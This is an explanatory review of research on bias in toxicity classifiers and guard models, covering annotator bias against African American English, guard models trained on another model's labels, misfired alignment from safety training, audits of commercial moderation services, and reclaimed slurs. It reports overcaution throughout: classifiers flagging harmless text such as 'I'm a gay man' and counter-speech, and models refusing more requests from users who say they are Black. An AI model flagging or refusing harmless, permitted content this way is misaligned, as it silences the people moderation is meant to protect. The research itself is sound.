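Annotators who misread friendly slang as hostile will label it toxic, and a classifier trained on their labels will learn to do the same. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied this for African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. In two widely used sets of labelled tweets, the more likely a tweet was to be in AAE, according to an automatic detector, the more likely annotators were to have called it offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in the first set) or abusive (0.35 in the second). A classifier trained on the first set wrongly called 46% of the inoffensive AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English.

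The selection of tweets may also have contributed to the bias, along with the annotators. The team that built the first set found its tweets by searching for terms from an online hate speech dictionary, which could have produced a skewed sample of AAE. Borkan and colleagues write more generally in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* that the same bias could come from who posts on a site, who labels the posts or how researchers select them.

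Sap and colleagues had separate groups of crowd workers rate the same 1,351 tweets, varying only the information each group received. When workers saw only the text, they judged that the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings of tweets in African American English. This fell to 33.1% when workers were told the dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have changed their ratings simply to avoid seeming prejudiced. They did not train a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment does not show how much of the classifier's bias would have disappeared.

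Annotators' beliefs also matter, but the evidence is correlational. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and answer questions about their views. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist (r = −0.57, about a third of the variation in ratings). They were also slightly more likely to rate AAE posts as racist (r = 0.09, less than 1% of the variation). Racist beliefs therefore explain missed anti-Black abuse much better than they explain false positives on AAE. White and Black annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts, so recruiting more Black annotators might not change those labels much.

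The researchers also compared Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts with ratings from a second set of annotators. The scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. That difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.056), so it is weak evidence that Perspective had learned one group's judgement.

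### Labels from another language model

Human labels are slow and expensive, so a developer may use a large language model to label the training data for a smaller guard model. The smaller model then learns the larger one's mistakes, including any from the larger model's pretraining or safety training. For example, a guard model that perfectly copied gpt-3.5-turbo's labels in Li and colleagues' test would wrongly flag just as many harmless comments. If the developer also used gpt-3.5-turbo to label the test set, the guard model would appear 100% accurate.

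A majority vote among several people can correct an error that only one of them makes. Having one model label more comments does not correct its errors, because the model tends to repeat the same kind of mistake.

The evidence that guard models inherit bias from machine-written labels is indirect. Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on human labels, and the classifiers reproduced the pattern in those labels on other collections of tweets, where they were more than twice as likely to call AAE tweets offensive or abusive. Training works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the labels. A direct test would be to train two copies of a guard model on the same comments, one with human labels and one with machine labels, and compare their errors for each group.

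### Safety training

Safety training teaches models to avoid stereotypes and harmful answers. A model can learn this too crudely and react to the mention of a group instead of what the text says about a person. Deng, Feng and colleagues call this misfired alignment in *The Wrong Kind of Right*, a June 2026 study of 25 models.

They built 2,032 pairs of questions about short stories. In one story, parents distrust a potential babysitter who has been a bad influence on their children. The babysitter is a transgender woman in one version and a man in the other, and the question is whether that person is untrustworthy with children. The story supports "yes" both times. GPT-5.5 answered "yes" for the man but "no" for the transgender woman, and added a warning against generalising from gender identity. The researchers measured how often this happened:

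misfired alignment rate = pairs with only the stereotyped-group question wrong / all pairs with the comparison question right

They also calculated how often a model did the reverse, accepting the negative evidence about the stereotyped group but rejecting it about the other. They call this the bias rate.

| Model | Misfired alignment rate | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 18.9% | 25.0% |
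| GPT-5.4 | 17.6% | 6.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| People (on a sample) | 0% | 0% |

Readers need the second column to interpret the first. GPT-5.4-nano had the highest misfired alignment rate of all 25 models, but it made the opposite error even more often. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and the two Claude models tested leaned significantly towards rejecting evidence against stereotyped groups, but they also got many of the comparison questions wrong. GPT-5.5, for instance, correctly answered 76% of the comparison questions and 74% of the questions about stereotyped groups, so many of its errors had little to do with which group the question named.

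Deng and colleagues tried to establish the cause in three ways. First, before the question about the stereotyped group, they added a sentence that began with words such as "It is not okay to assume" and then stated the stereotype. Misfired alignment rose in every model, by 64 percentage points in the small Llama-3.2-3B, 12 in GPT-5.5 and 3 in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The added sentence clearly caused the increase, so the test shows how models respond to a fairness warning. It doesn't show where they learned the response, and for some models the sentence may have acted as a hint to answer "no".

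Second, they compared three open models with their versions from before instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests and usually includes safety examples. The misfired alignment rate rose from 1.3% to 6.2% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 4.6% to 6.3% in Gemma-3-27B. In Mistral-7B it fell from 12.3% to 5.7%, but the researchers treat that result as inconclusive because the earlier version answered "no" to most comparison questions. Instruction training changes much more than a model's safety behaviour, so even the two increases can't be attributed to safety training alone.

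Third, they traced how the answer developed from layer to layer in the same three models. In 50% to 97% of the failures they examined, a middle layer favoured the correct "yes" before the final layer switched to "no". This never happened in the pairs that the model got right. Switching off ten attention heads, small components that move information between words, corrected 83% of the failures in Llama and 80% in Mistral, but only 17% in Gemma, the largest of the three. The heads therefore helped cause the failures in Llama and Mistral, but this does not show that safety training created them.

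None of these questions asked for a toxicity label. A model that rejects a true statement because it names a group might also flag a harmless comment for the same reason, but that is an inference. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) examines a closer case, a safety classifier that describes a user's intent before labelling the request. On one test set, many of its false positives were reactions to words associated with harm, and it sometimes described a harmless intent correctly but still labelled the request harmful. That classifier had learned from labelled examples, so ordinary training on labels can also produce a reliance on surface cues. On two other test sets, most of its errors were missed harmful requests.

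Safety training can also hide an association without removing it. In *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023) repeated the GPT-3 test on InstructGPT, a later OpenAI model trained to avoid biased and toxic output. InstructGPT produced few violent continuations when the prompt mentioned Muslims, but several times more when the prompt used common Muslim names instead. ChatGPT showed a much stronger bias with either wording. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports a similar pattern in newer models, which suppressed stereotypes on tasks that resembled a bias test but not on others. This is another reason for auditors not to rely on template sentences alone.

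### Written policies

A policy can treat groups differently by design, but it can also introduce bias by leaving a hard case unresolved. For example, a policy may ban slurs except when people use them about their own group. A classifier that sees only the text can't tell who is speaking, so it has to guess, and its guess will depend on associations from its earlier training.

Small differences in wording can change many verdicts. In Sap and colleagues' 2019 experiment, the workers who saw only the text called AAE tweets offensive to themselves 26.9% of the time, but said the tweets could offend someone 42.5% of the time. A policy that bans "offensive" language without specifying who must be offended leaves that choice to the classifier. These answers came from people, but language models also respond to policy wording, since they flagged at a lower rate under Bluesky's detailed rules.

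Detailed definitions of toxicity don't guarantee fair labels. Sap and colleagues note that the annotators of both Twitter datasets worked from such definitions, and their labels were still biased against African American English (AAE).

### Tracing a particular error

A guard model might flag a harmless comment by a gay man because the word "gay" appeared near abuse in the pretraining text, because annotators labelled similar comments as toxic, or because safety training made the model more likely to flag comments on the topic. The flag looks the same in each case, so researchers need a different experiment to test for each cause.

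| Suspected source | What to change | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Pretrain on different text, then repeat the later training | All the training data and a large computing budget |
| Human labels | Have better-informed annotators relabel the same comments, then retrain | The labelled data and the model from before that training |
| Another model's labels | Replace them with human labels, then retrain | The same |
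| Safety training | Train matching versions with and without the safety examples | The safety data and the model from before that training |
| Written policy | Rewrite the rule that the verdict depends on | Control of the policy prompt |

Pretraining a large model twice is usually too expensive. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) instead trained two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's. They repeated every combination with three random seeds to avoid mistaking chance variation for an effect of the data. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as giving a different answer when the same choice is worded differently. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data.

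Those biases are not toxicity errors, and the result seems to conflict with the studies that found later training data more important. The findings may differ because a labelled toxicity dataset teaches a model which comments are toxic, while general instruction data doesn't. The same swap could be tried on guard models to find the cause of false positives on comments about Muslims. The likely cause would be pretraining if the errors stayed with the pretrained model when the labelled dataset changed, or the labels if the errors moved with the dataset.

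Outsiders can't run this experiment on a closed model such as GPT-5.5, because they have neither its training data nor its earlier versions. Deng and colleagues could measure its answers but not look inside it. An auditor can rewrite the policy prompt, but if the error disappears, the old wording may only have exposed a bias that the model learned earlier. If the error remains, any part of the training could be the cause. Comparing two releases of the model rarely identifies the cause either, because the company may have changed the pretraining text, the labels and the safety training all at once.

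## Harmless text flagged because it mentions a group

The word "gay" alone can raise the toxicity score of "I'm a gay man" because the word is common in abusive training data, even though the sentence contains no insult, threat or complaint.

A higher score leads to a flag only if it crosses the platform's threshold. Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial services in *Lost in Moderation* (2025). They swapped group names and found that "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than its counterpart "straight". With that difference, a harmless comment that scored 0.5 with "straight" would score 0.74 with "gay", and a platform with a threshold of 0.7 would flag only the second version. The broader label "LGBTQ+" added just 0.05, so the effect depends heavily on the exact word.

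### The services and the tests

Much of the evidence comes from three audits published in 2025. Together they covered eight classifiers, including language models, older systems and some of unknown type.

| Classifier | Type | Audited by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with Anthropic's published moderation prompt | General-purpose language model | Proebsting and colleagues |
| Llama Guard | Guard model | Proebsting and colleagues |
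| Google Cloud | Language model (PaLM 2) adapted for moderation | All three |
| OpenAI's endpoint | Purpose-built model, details undisclosed | All three |
| Perspective | Older classifier built on BERT | All three |
| Clarifai | Older classifier built on BERT | Achara and Chhabra |
| Amazon Comprehend | Undisclosed | Hartmann and colleagues |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | Undisclosed | Hartmann and colleagues |

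Proebsting and colleagues ran about 568,000 texts from seven datasets through five services. Most were online comments, tweets and template sentences. The other 24,000 resembled what people might ask an AI system to write, and included film plots and summaries of television episodes. The researchers sorted the texts by nine groups: men, women, Christians, followers of other religions, straight people, LGBT people, white people, non-white people and disabled people. They then looked only at the harmless texts.

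Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five services between March and August 2024. They used four datasets, each half hateful and half harmless, and compared eight marginalised groups. Achara and Chhabra tested four services on Jigsaw comments that mentioned a single group, and on 1,147 political comments from Reddit. They compared how often each service flagged comments about different groups, whether or not the comments were toxic.

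These results describe the services as they were around 2024. OpenAI, for example, has released a newer moderation model than the one Achara and Chhabra tested.

### Changing only the name

Hartmann and colleagues paired 34 terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant ones, such as "Muslim" with "Christian", and swapped them in 25,738 template sentences and 9,190 real posts. "Being Muslim is fun" scored an average of 0.42 across the five services, while "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. Terms for LGBT people raised the score in every service, in both the templates and the real posts. Terms for women and Black people had small effects. Terms for Asian and Latino people often scored lower than "white". For example, "Being Asian is fun" averaged 0.21, compared with 0.33 for "Being white is fun".

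The swaps changed scores more in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, probably because hateful sentences already score close to the maximum. However, the evidence from real harmless posts is limited because 85% of the posts available for swapping were hateful.

Dominant groups can be affected too. In the audit by Proebsting and colleagues, Claude wrongly flagged 495 of roughly 1,500 harmless template sentences with terms for white people, about five times its overall rate on that dataset. OpenAI's endpoint, which the company had trained on similar templates, flagged almost no harmless sentences about most groups. Its rate for LGBT terms was still 3.6 times the overall rate, but this was only 79 of 7,400 sentences, or about 1%.

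More recent prompted models seem to have largely stopped making this error on simple sentences. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash in September 2026. Wang and Song filled each of 96 harmless HateCheck templates with the same seven groups, and the differences in false positives between groups largely disappeared. The differences that remained in the full suite came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

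Wang and Song's result is encouraging, but 96 templates are a narrow test. HateCheck has also been public since 2020, so the models may have seen its sentences in training. Jigsaw's earlier work found more bias in real comments than in templates, and the result doesn't show how these four models would treat a long argument about religion or immigration.

### Which groups attract false flags in longer text

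The table gives the speech suppression ratios that Proebsting and colleagues found for comments, tweets and templates combined. A ratio of 2 means the service flagged harmless text about the group at twice its rate for all harmless text. The table leaves out Google Cloud and Perspective because their ratios use median scores instead of flags.

| Group mentioned | OpenAI | Llama Guard | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
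| Non-Christian religions | 2.19 | 2.05 | 1.80 |
| White people | 2.04 | 2.33 | 1.97 |
| Non-white people | 1.35 | 2.27 | 1.25 |
| Women | 1.65 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| Men | 1.59 | 1.33 | 1.35 |
| LGBT people | 1.35 | 1.42 | 0.92 |
| Christians | 1.23 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Straight people | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.65 |
| Disabled people | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

The paper concludes that services suppress text about every group except straight people and Christians. The table supports this for most groups, but the ratios for text about disabled people are below 1 for all three services. Claude also flagged harmless text about LGBT people slightly less often than average. The most consistent problem was false flags on text about non-Christian religions. After accounting for text length, slurs, the type of dataset and any other groups mentioned, Proebsting and colleagues found that naming a non-Christian religion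 multiplied the odds of a false flag by about three for OpenAI, four for Claude and five for Llama Guard.

The rates behind these ratios are high. In the largest dataset, OpenAI's endpoint flagged 12,663 of the 24,955 harmless comments that mentioned a non-Christian religion, or 51%. Claude flagged about 63% of the harmless comments that mentioned white people. Part of Claude's rate may come from Anthropic's prompt, which also included instructions to block harmful misinformation and conspiracy theories. The people who labelled the comments were looking for toxicity, not misinformation, so a polite comment that spread a conspiracy theory would count as a false positive even if Claude had followed its instructions correctly.

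The services made fewer errors on the AI-related texts, but the gaps between groups were sometimes wider. OpenAI's overall false positive rate fell from about 20% on the comments to 3%, but its rate for texts about men was 5.05 times its overall rate. Claude flagged about 25% of the harmless texts about men, almost three times its overall rate.

This does not show bias against the word "man", because the researchers found films about men through lists of films about brothers, kings, princes and fathers, which may contain more fighting than average. When they read 50 of Claude's false positives from the AI-related texts, 32 involved violence. Some of the ratios are also based on very few errors. OpenAI's 5.05 comes from 72 flagged texts, and one of Llama Guard's highest ratios, 10.5 for film plots about non-Christian religions, comes from only one.

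Achara and Chhabra found the largest gaps for sexual orientation in all four services they tested. OpenAI's endpoint had a gap of 13 percentage points between comments about straight people and comments about other orientations, compared with 7 points for gender, 5 for ethnicity and 3 for disability. The gap for sexual orientation was 17 points in comments that also mentioned gender. The disability figure compares comments about physical disability with comments about other disabilities, so it doesn't show how the service treats disabled people compared with everyone else.

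### Different groups, different reasons

Separate scores for each type of harm can show how a service mislabels harmless text, which a single toxicity score can't. Proebsting and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google Cloud and Llama Guard were more likely to label harmless text as self-harm when it was about disability. The services also tended to label harmless text as sexual when it was about gay or straight people, and as hateful when it was about non-Christian religions. These errors match familiar stereotypes, except for those affecting text about straight people.

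Knowing which category of harm a classifier wrongly assigns helps a developer choose a correction. For example, adding friendly sentences about disabled people to the hate speech examples might do little for a classifier that flags mentions of disability as self-harm.

Hartmann and colleagues looked for the individual words responsible. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it, to divide the classifier's score among the words in a text. They hid different combinations of words, sent each version to the service and averaged how much the score changed when a particular word was present. This took more than a million queries, even though they analysed only texts that the services had misclassified.

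On one dataset, the five words that contributed most to OpenAI's false positives were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". Of the 50 words that contributed most to Google Cloud's false positives, 26 were identity terms. This is good evidence that group names help cause these errors. The analysis left out correct classifications, so it doesn't show how often the services correctly classified text containing the same words.

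The researchers also sampled 928 false positives and sorted them by hand. Neutral sentences apparently flagged only for naming a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false positives, 20% of Amazon's, 18% of Google Cloud's, 15% of OpenAI's and 6% of Perspective's. Flagging sentences like "I'm a gay man" is a common error, but most false positives in the sample had another explanation. Many were factual descriptions of hateful events or views, which made up 35% of Google Cloud's false positives.

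### Answering abuse

Counter-speech challenges hate, often by quoting it or responding to it directly. Someone might write, "Calling Muslims terrorists is bigotry, and I'm tired of reading it here." The comment names a group and puts a hostile word next to it, as an abusive comment would. Only the rest of the sentence shows that the writer objects. A classifier that relies on particular words will give it a high score for the same reason it gives one to "I'm a gay man", and the hostile word makes the error more likely.

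Missing context adds to the problem. A classifier that receives only a reply such as "No, you're the ones who should leave" can't determine whether it defends immigrants or attacks them, because that depends on the post above it.

In the sample that Hartmann and colleagues sorted by hand, counter-speech made up 6% of OpenAI's false positives, 7% of Microsoft's and 9% of those from each of the other three services. These percentages don't show how likely a service is to flag a given piece of counter-speech. If counter-speech was rare in the datasets, a service could have flagged most of it, and it could still have made up only 9% of that service's false positives.

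HateCheck measures the error rate more directly because it contains a known number of counter-speech cases. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) used it to test small versions of three open language models, Llama 3, Mistral and Flan-T5, and found that counter-speech was the hardest case for them. In Wang and Song's September 2026 tests, MiniMax M3.1 Flash misclassified 27 of 173 counter-speech cases (16%), although its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases) was 95%. Counter-speech can therefore still be a problem for a current model even when swapping the group's name makes little difference.

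The error can also leave a discussion worse off than no moderation would. If the classifier misses an abusive post because it uses coded language, but flags a reply that explains what the post means, the platform may remove the reply and leave the abusive post up.

### Why the audits disagree about the worst service

Hartmann and colleagues found Google Cloud the least accurate service. In their clearest example, it labeled 385 of 400 machine-generated sentences about Jewish people as toxic, though only half were. Even if it caught all 200 toxic sentences, it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. The table shows that it also flagged far too much ordinary text in both Civil Comments, which contains long public comments, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which focuses on implied stereotypes.

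| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: toxic missed | SBIC: harmless flagged | SBIC: toxic missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Cloud | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Achara and Chhabra reached almost the opposite conclusion. Of the four services they tested, Google Cloud treated groups the most evenly and was close to a random labeller, while OpenAI's endpoint treated them the least evenly. Proebsting and colleagues found that Perspective treated groups the most evenly overall.

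Much of the conflict between these findings comes from how bias was measured. Achara and Chhabra compared flag rates between groups, and a service that flags nearly everything will have similar rates for every group. They noted that Google Cloud flagged a much larger share of comments than the other services. Ratios can hide the same problem. In the audit by Proebsting and colleagues, Google Cloud's highest ratio on ordinary comments was only 1.20.

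This also helps explain why raising the threshold widened the gaps for Google Cloud but narrowed them for Perspective. Suppose a service flags 95% of comments about one group and 93% of comments about another at a threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.7 might cut those rates to 80% and 60%, widening the gap from 2 points to 20. For a service that gives lower scores, the same change might bring both rates close to zero and narrow the gap. Achara and Chhabra's main comparison used a threshold of 0.5 for Perspective, although Perspective's documentation recommended at least 0.7.

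Google Cloud's categories probably also contribute to its false positives. Besides toxicity and violence, it scores text for topics such as religion, health, politics and finance. A harmless sentence about a synagogue should score highly for religion. If an auditor treats a high score in any category as a flag, as Achara and Chhabra did, that correct score counts as a false positive.

The same problem could have affected the 385 sentences. In that dataset, Google Cloud's false positive rate reached 99% among the texts about Jewish people and disabled people, groups one would expect the religion and health categories to pick up. It could also explain why replacing "Christian" with "Muslim" barely changed Google Cloud's scores, which Hartmann and colleagues found hard to reconcile with their other results. Both words are religious, so a religion category would raise the scores for both. In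 the template sentences used by Proebsting and colleagues, Google Cloud's ratio was 2.16 for both Christians and other religions.

*Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024), an earlier audit of four of the same services, provides some evidence against this explanation. The researchers called Google Cloud's excessive flagging "puzzling" and reported that it persisted with different sets of categories, although they couldn't rule out a mistake of their own. The topic categories may therefore account for only part of the problem.

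The type of text explains some of the disagreement about OpenAI's endpoint. It was the least biased when Hartmann and colleagues swapped group names, a test that resembles the templates OpenAI used in training, but it did much worse on real comments about non-Christian religions. It may have learned to ignore a group's name in a short sentence without learning to handle arguments about the group, although it also did well when the researchers swapped names in real posts.

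To choose a service, a platform would need to measure errors on its own comments, with the categories and threshold it intends to use, rather than rely on any of these rankings.

### Whether heavy abuse justifies caution

There is a reasonable case for treating comments about some groups with more suspicion. In Jigsaw's data, comments that mentioned gay people were more than three times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. So an ambiguous comment is more likely to be abusive if it mentions gay people, when nothing else helps to interpret it. Missing abuse also does harm, and Proebsting and colleagues accept that AI companies can have good reasons to err on the side of caution.

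"I'm a gay man" isn't ambiguous, however much abuse other people write about gay men. The extra flags also silence some of the people whom cautious flagging is supposed to protect. The false positive rates in the audits by Proebsting and colleagues and Hartmann and colleagues count only text that the datasets treat as harmless, so more abuse against a group can't by itself raise that group's rate. This reasoning doesn't apply to the gaps that Achara and Chhabra found, because their comparison includes toxic comments.

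The reply also assumes that the text labeled harmless is harmless. Proebsting and colleagues read 50 of OpenAI's false positives from the comment datasets and found that 23 expressed bias against a group. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed their sample and judged 10% of OpenAI's supposed false positives and 13% of Perspective's to be hateful. If comments about heavily abused groups are more often borderline, disputed labels could explain some of the excess. Disputed labels can't easily explain the name-swap results, where the rest of the sentence stays the same and "gay" still scores higher than "straight".

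The two SBIC columns in the table give some idea of how much abuse the extra flags catch. Microsoft's service flagged 32% of harmless posts and missed 42% of hateful ones, while Amazon's did better on both, at 13% and 25%. Google Cloud flagged half of the harmless posts, almost four times Amazon's rate, but missed only slightly fewer hateful ones than Amazon. These rates cover all the posts together, so they don't show how much abuse the extra flags catch for any particular group, but they do show that a service that flags more harmless text doesn't always catch much more abuse.

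Cautious flagging is easier to defend when flagged comments go to a human moderator, who can restore them. Proebsting and colleagues note that filters on AI-generated text must work in real time and without human review. If such a filter wrongly blocks a story about a Muslim family, nobody can correct the mistake before the user sees the result.

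## Dialect and reclaimed slurs

A toxicity classifier can be biased against a group that the text never mentions. Someone who writes in African American English (AAE), or greets a friend with a slur for their own group, gives a clue to their identity through wording alone. That wording can lead the classifier to label a harmless message toxic, and an audit that only swaps "Black" for "white" in test sentences would miss this bias.

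### Prejudice triggered by dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) compared how language models judged speakers of African American English (AAE) and of standard American English. One AAE text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy". The researchers put each text into a prompt about the speaker, without mentioning race, and measured which adjectives the model associated more strongly with the AAE version. They borrowed the design from linguists, who play listeners recordings in two dialects and ask what the speakers are like.

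"AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that the models associated with African American English were more negative than the ones Americans had chosen to describe African Americans in any of a series of surveys going back to 1933. For the older models, they included "lazy", "stupid", "rude" and "aggressive". When the models were asked about African Americans explicitly, the strongest associations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive. Both models had been trained on human feedback, which apparently taught them to avoid open stereotypes without removing the prejudice against the dialect.

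Hofmann and colleagues found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against errors adequately explained the stereotypes that models associated with African American English (AAE). They tested these explanations using Appalachian English and texts containing random noise. Texts with more AAE features also produced stronger stereotypes.

These tests asked about the speaker, not about whether the text was toxic. "Rude" and "aggressive" are close to the usual definition of toxicity, though, so the same prejudice could plausibly affect a toxicity verdict. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested this directly on 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test used 20 short messages expressing frustration or confrontation, each in standard English and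 in AAE. For each model, the measure was:

dialect gap = share of AAE messages called toxic − share of standard messages called toxic

The average gap was 9.1 percentage points, and 18 of the 19 models labeled the AAE versions toxic more often. All 19 labeled them angry more often, by an average of 15.3 points, although this difference was statistically significant in only nine models.

In a separate experiment, Törnberg changed only the first name in short self-introductions. The table shows the effects of AAE and of a name associated with Black Americans, in percentage points averaged over the 19 models.

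| Judgement | Black name instead of white name | AAE instead of standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Hireable | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Professional tone | −0.9 | −77.4 |
| Toxic | not tested | +9.1 |

On hireability, a Black name slightly helped the applicant, while AAE hurt the applicant a lot. Hofmann and colleagues found the same reversal. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily see. This may also be why Hartmann and colleagues found only small effects when they swapped in terms that refer to Black people.

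The toxicity gap is much smaller than the gap for professional tone, but it is harder to excuse. Many employers expect standard English at work, so a model that rates "ain't" as unprofessional at least reflects a real convention, though Törnberg sees no linguistic basis for the penalty. That convention doesn't justify a higher toxicity score, because "ain't" doesn't make a message more hurtful.

Twenty pairs of messages are too few to estimate the gap precisely, especially for a single model. Törnberg also produced the AAE versions by applying a list of nine grammatical features, so they may contain more of these features than ordinary posts do. Hofmann and colleagues found that denser dialect strengthened the stereotype. If the same is true here, the gap in real posts could be smaller.

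*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* studies a related judgement, anger, using 2.7 million real tweets from the Los Angeles area, 875 of which annotators labelled for emotion.

*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports that GPT and BERT-based models wrongly detected anger more than twice as often in African American English (AAE) tweets as in general American English ones. For SpanEmo, a widely used emotion classifier, the false positive rate was 25% for general American English and 60% for AAE. Only African American annotators fluent in AAE labelled the tweets with the most AAE features, so unfamiliarity with the dialect is unlikely to have distorted those labels. The two sets of tweets differed in content as well as dialect, unlike Törnberg's matched pairs, so content may explain part of the gap. The results also concern anger, and an angry message is not necessarily toxic.

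*Who Speaks Matters* (2025) found that adding dialect markers to a text changed models' hate speech verdicts more often than stating the speaker's identity outright. Larger models changed their verdicts less often. A verdict can change to or from hate speech, so the result doesn't show that dialect always leads to more flags.

### Telling the model about the dialect

Sap and colleagues found that crowd workers were less likely to judge a tweet offensive when told it was in AAE. *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Okpala and Cheng, 2025) found that giving a language model the same information backfired.

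Researchers had models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 label seven hate speech datasets, trained classifiers on those labels, and ran the classifiers on tweets in African American English (AAE) and standard English. The classifiers were more likely to label AAE tweets as "hate", "offensive" or "abuse", and they had a higher false positive rate for AAE. When the labelling prompt mentioned the dialect, AAE tweets were given those labels even more often.

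The experiment is fairly direct evidence that a classifier trained on a language model's labels can be biased against AAE. It doesn't show that machine labels are worse than human ones, because classifiers trained on human labels had the same bias in Sap and colleagues' tests.

It is unclear why the extra information made things worse. A crowd worker who learns that a tweet is in AAE may realise that an unfamiliar phrase is ordinary slang. A language model may instead treat the dialect's name as another cue for hostility. Stated identity and dialect can also have opposite effects on other tasks. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that two open models refused more requests when users said they were Black, but almost none when the request was in AAE. Platforms should therefore test any mention of dialect in a policy prompt before adopting it.

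### Slurs used by gender-queer authors

The same words, including a reclaimed slur, can be friendly or abusive depending on who writes them. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) measured how much the author matters. They collected tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, turned 109 of the tweets into templates, such as "Dear GOD I wish I had another [slur] coworker", and filled each template with different slurs for LGBT people.

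Six gender-queer annotators labelled the posts, with two people judging each one. They decided whether the post would be harmful if its author belonged to the group that the slur targets (an in-group author), and if the author did not. They considered 15.5% of the posts harmful if written by an in-group author and 82.4% harmful if written by anyone else.

Without information about the author, GPT-3.5 caught 97% of the posts that were harmful even if an in-group member wrote them, but only 18% of its flags were correct. If it had flagged every post, 15.5% of its flags would have been correct, which is almost as good. These figures imply that GPT-3.5 flagged roughly 80% of the harmless posts. Llama 2 flagged roughly 70%, and Mistral 7B, which missed more of the harmful posts, flagged roughly 40%.

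The three models' scores also depended heavily on which slur a post contained. The slur explained at least 19% of the variation in those scores, compared with at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' labels.

Dorn and colleagues then told the models that an in-group member had written the post, which barely changed Llama 2's results. Adding four worked examples, each with an explanation, helped much more. The share of Llama 2's flags that were correct rose from 19% to 40%, while the share of harmful posts it caught fell from 90% to 78%. By the same calculation as before, it now flagged only about 20% of the harmless posts. Most of its flags were still wrong, largely because few of the posts were harmful.

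The rarity of harmful posts also complicates one of the paper's main conclusions, that the models did worst on posts whose wording showed that the author was in-group. One such post used "us" for the group that the slur named. No model's F1 exceeded 0.24 on these 464 posts. The reported detection rates are all consistent with only 15 of the posts being harmful. With so few, even a modest false positive rate gives a very low F1. If 15 is right, GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged about 60% of the harmless posts in this subset, compared with 80% in the full set, so the models may have picked up some of the cues.

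The error rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary posts, because the researchers chose tweets that another classifier, Detoxify, had scored as highly toxic. The language models are also old, but reclaimed slurs were still a weak point for the newer ones that Wang and Song tested.

### Disagreement within the community

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) found in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* that members of a targeted group often disagree about which uses of a slur are harmless, though they seem like the natural people to ask. The researchers chose 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (here the anti-gay slur) and the b-word. Six to nine people from the relevant community labelled each set, 21 people in all.

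The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but allows more than two annotators. The table shows agreement on whether a use was reclaimed, assuming the author was in-group. It also shows the average gap between Perspective's identity attack score and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported as hate speech.

| Slur | Agreement on "reclaimed" (alpha) | Perspective's distance from annotators, in-group author | Perspective's distance from annotators, out-group author |
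|---|---|---|---|
| b-word | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| f-word | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| n-word | −0.03 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

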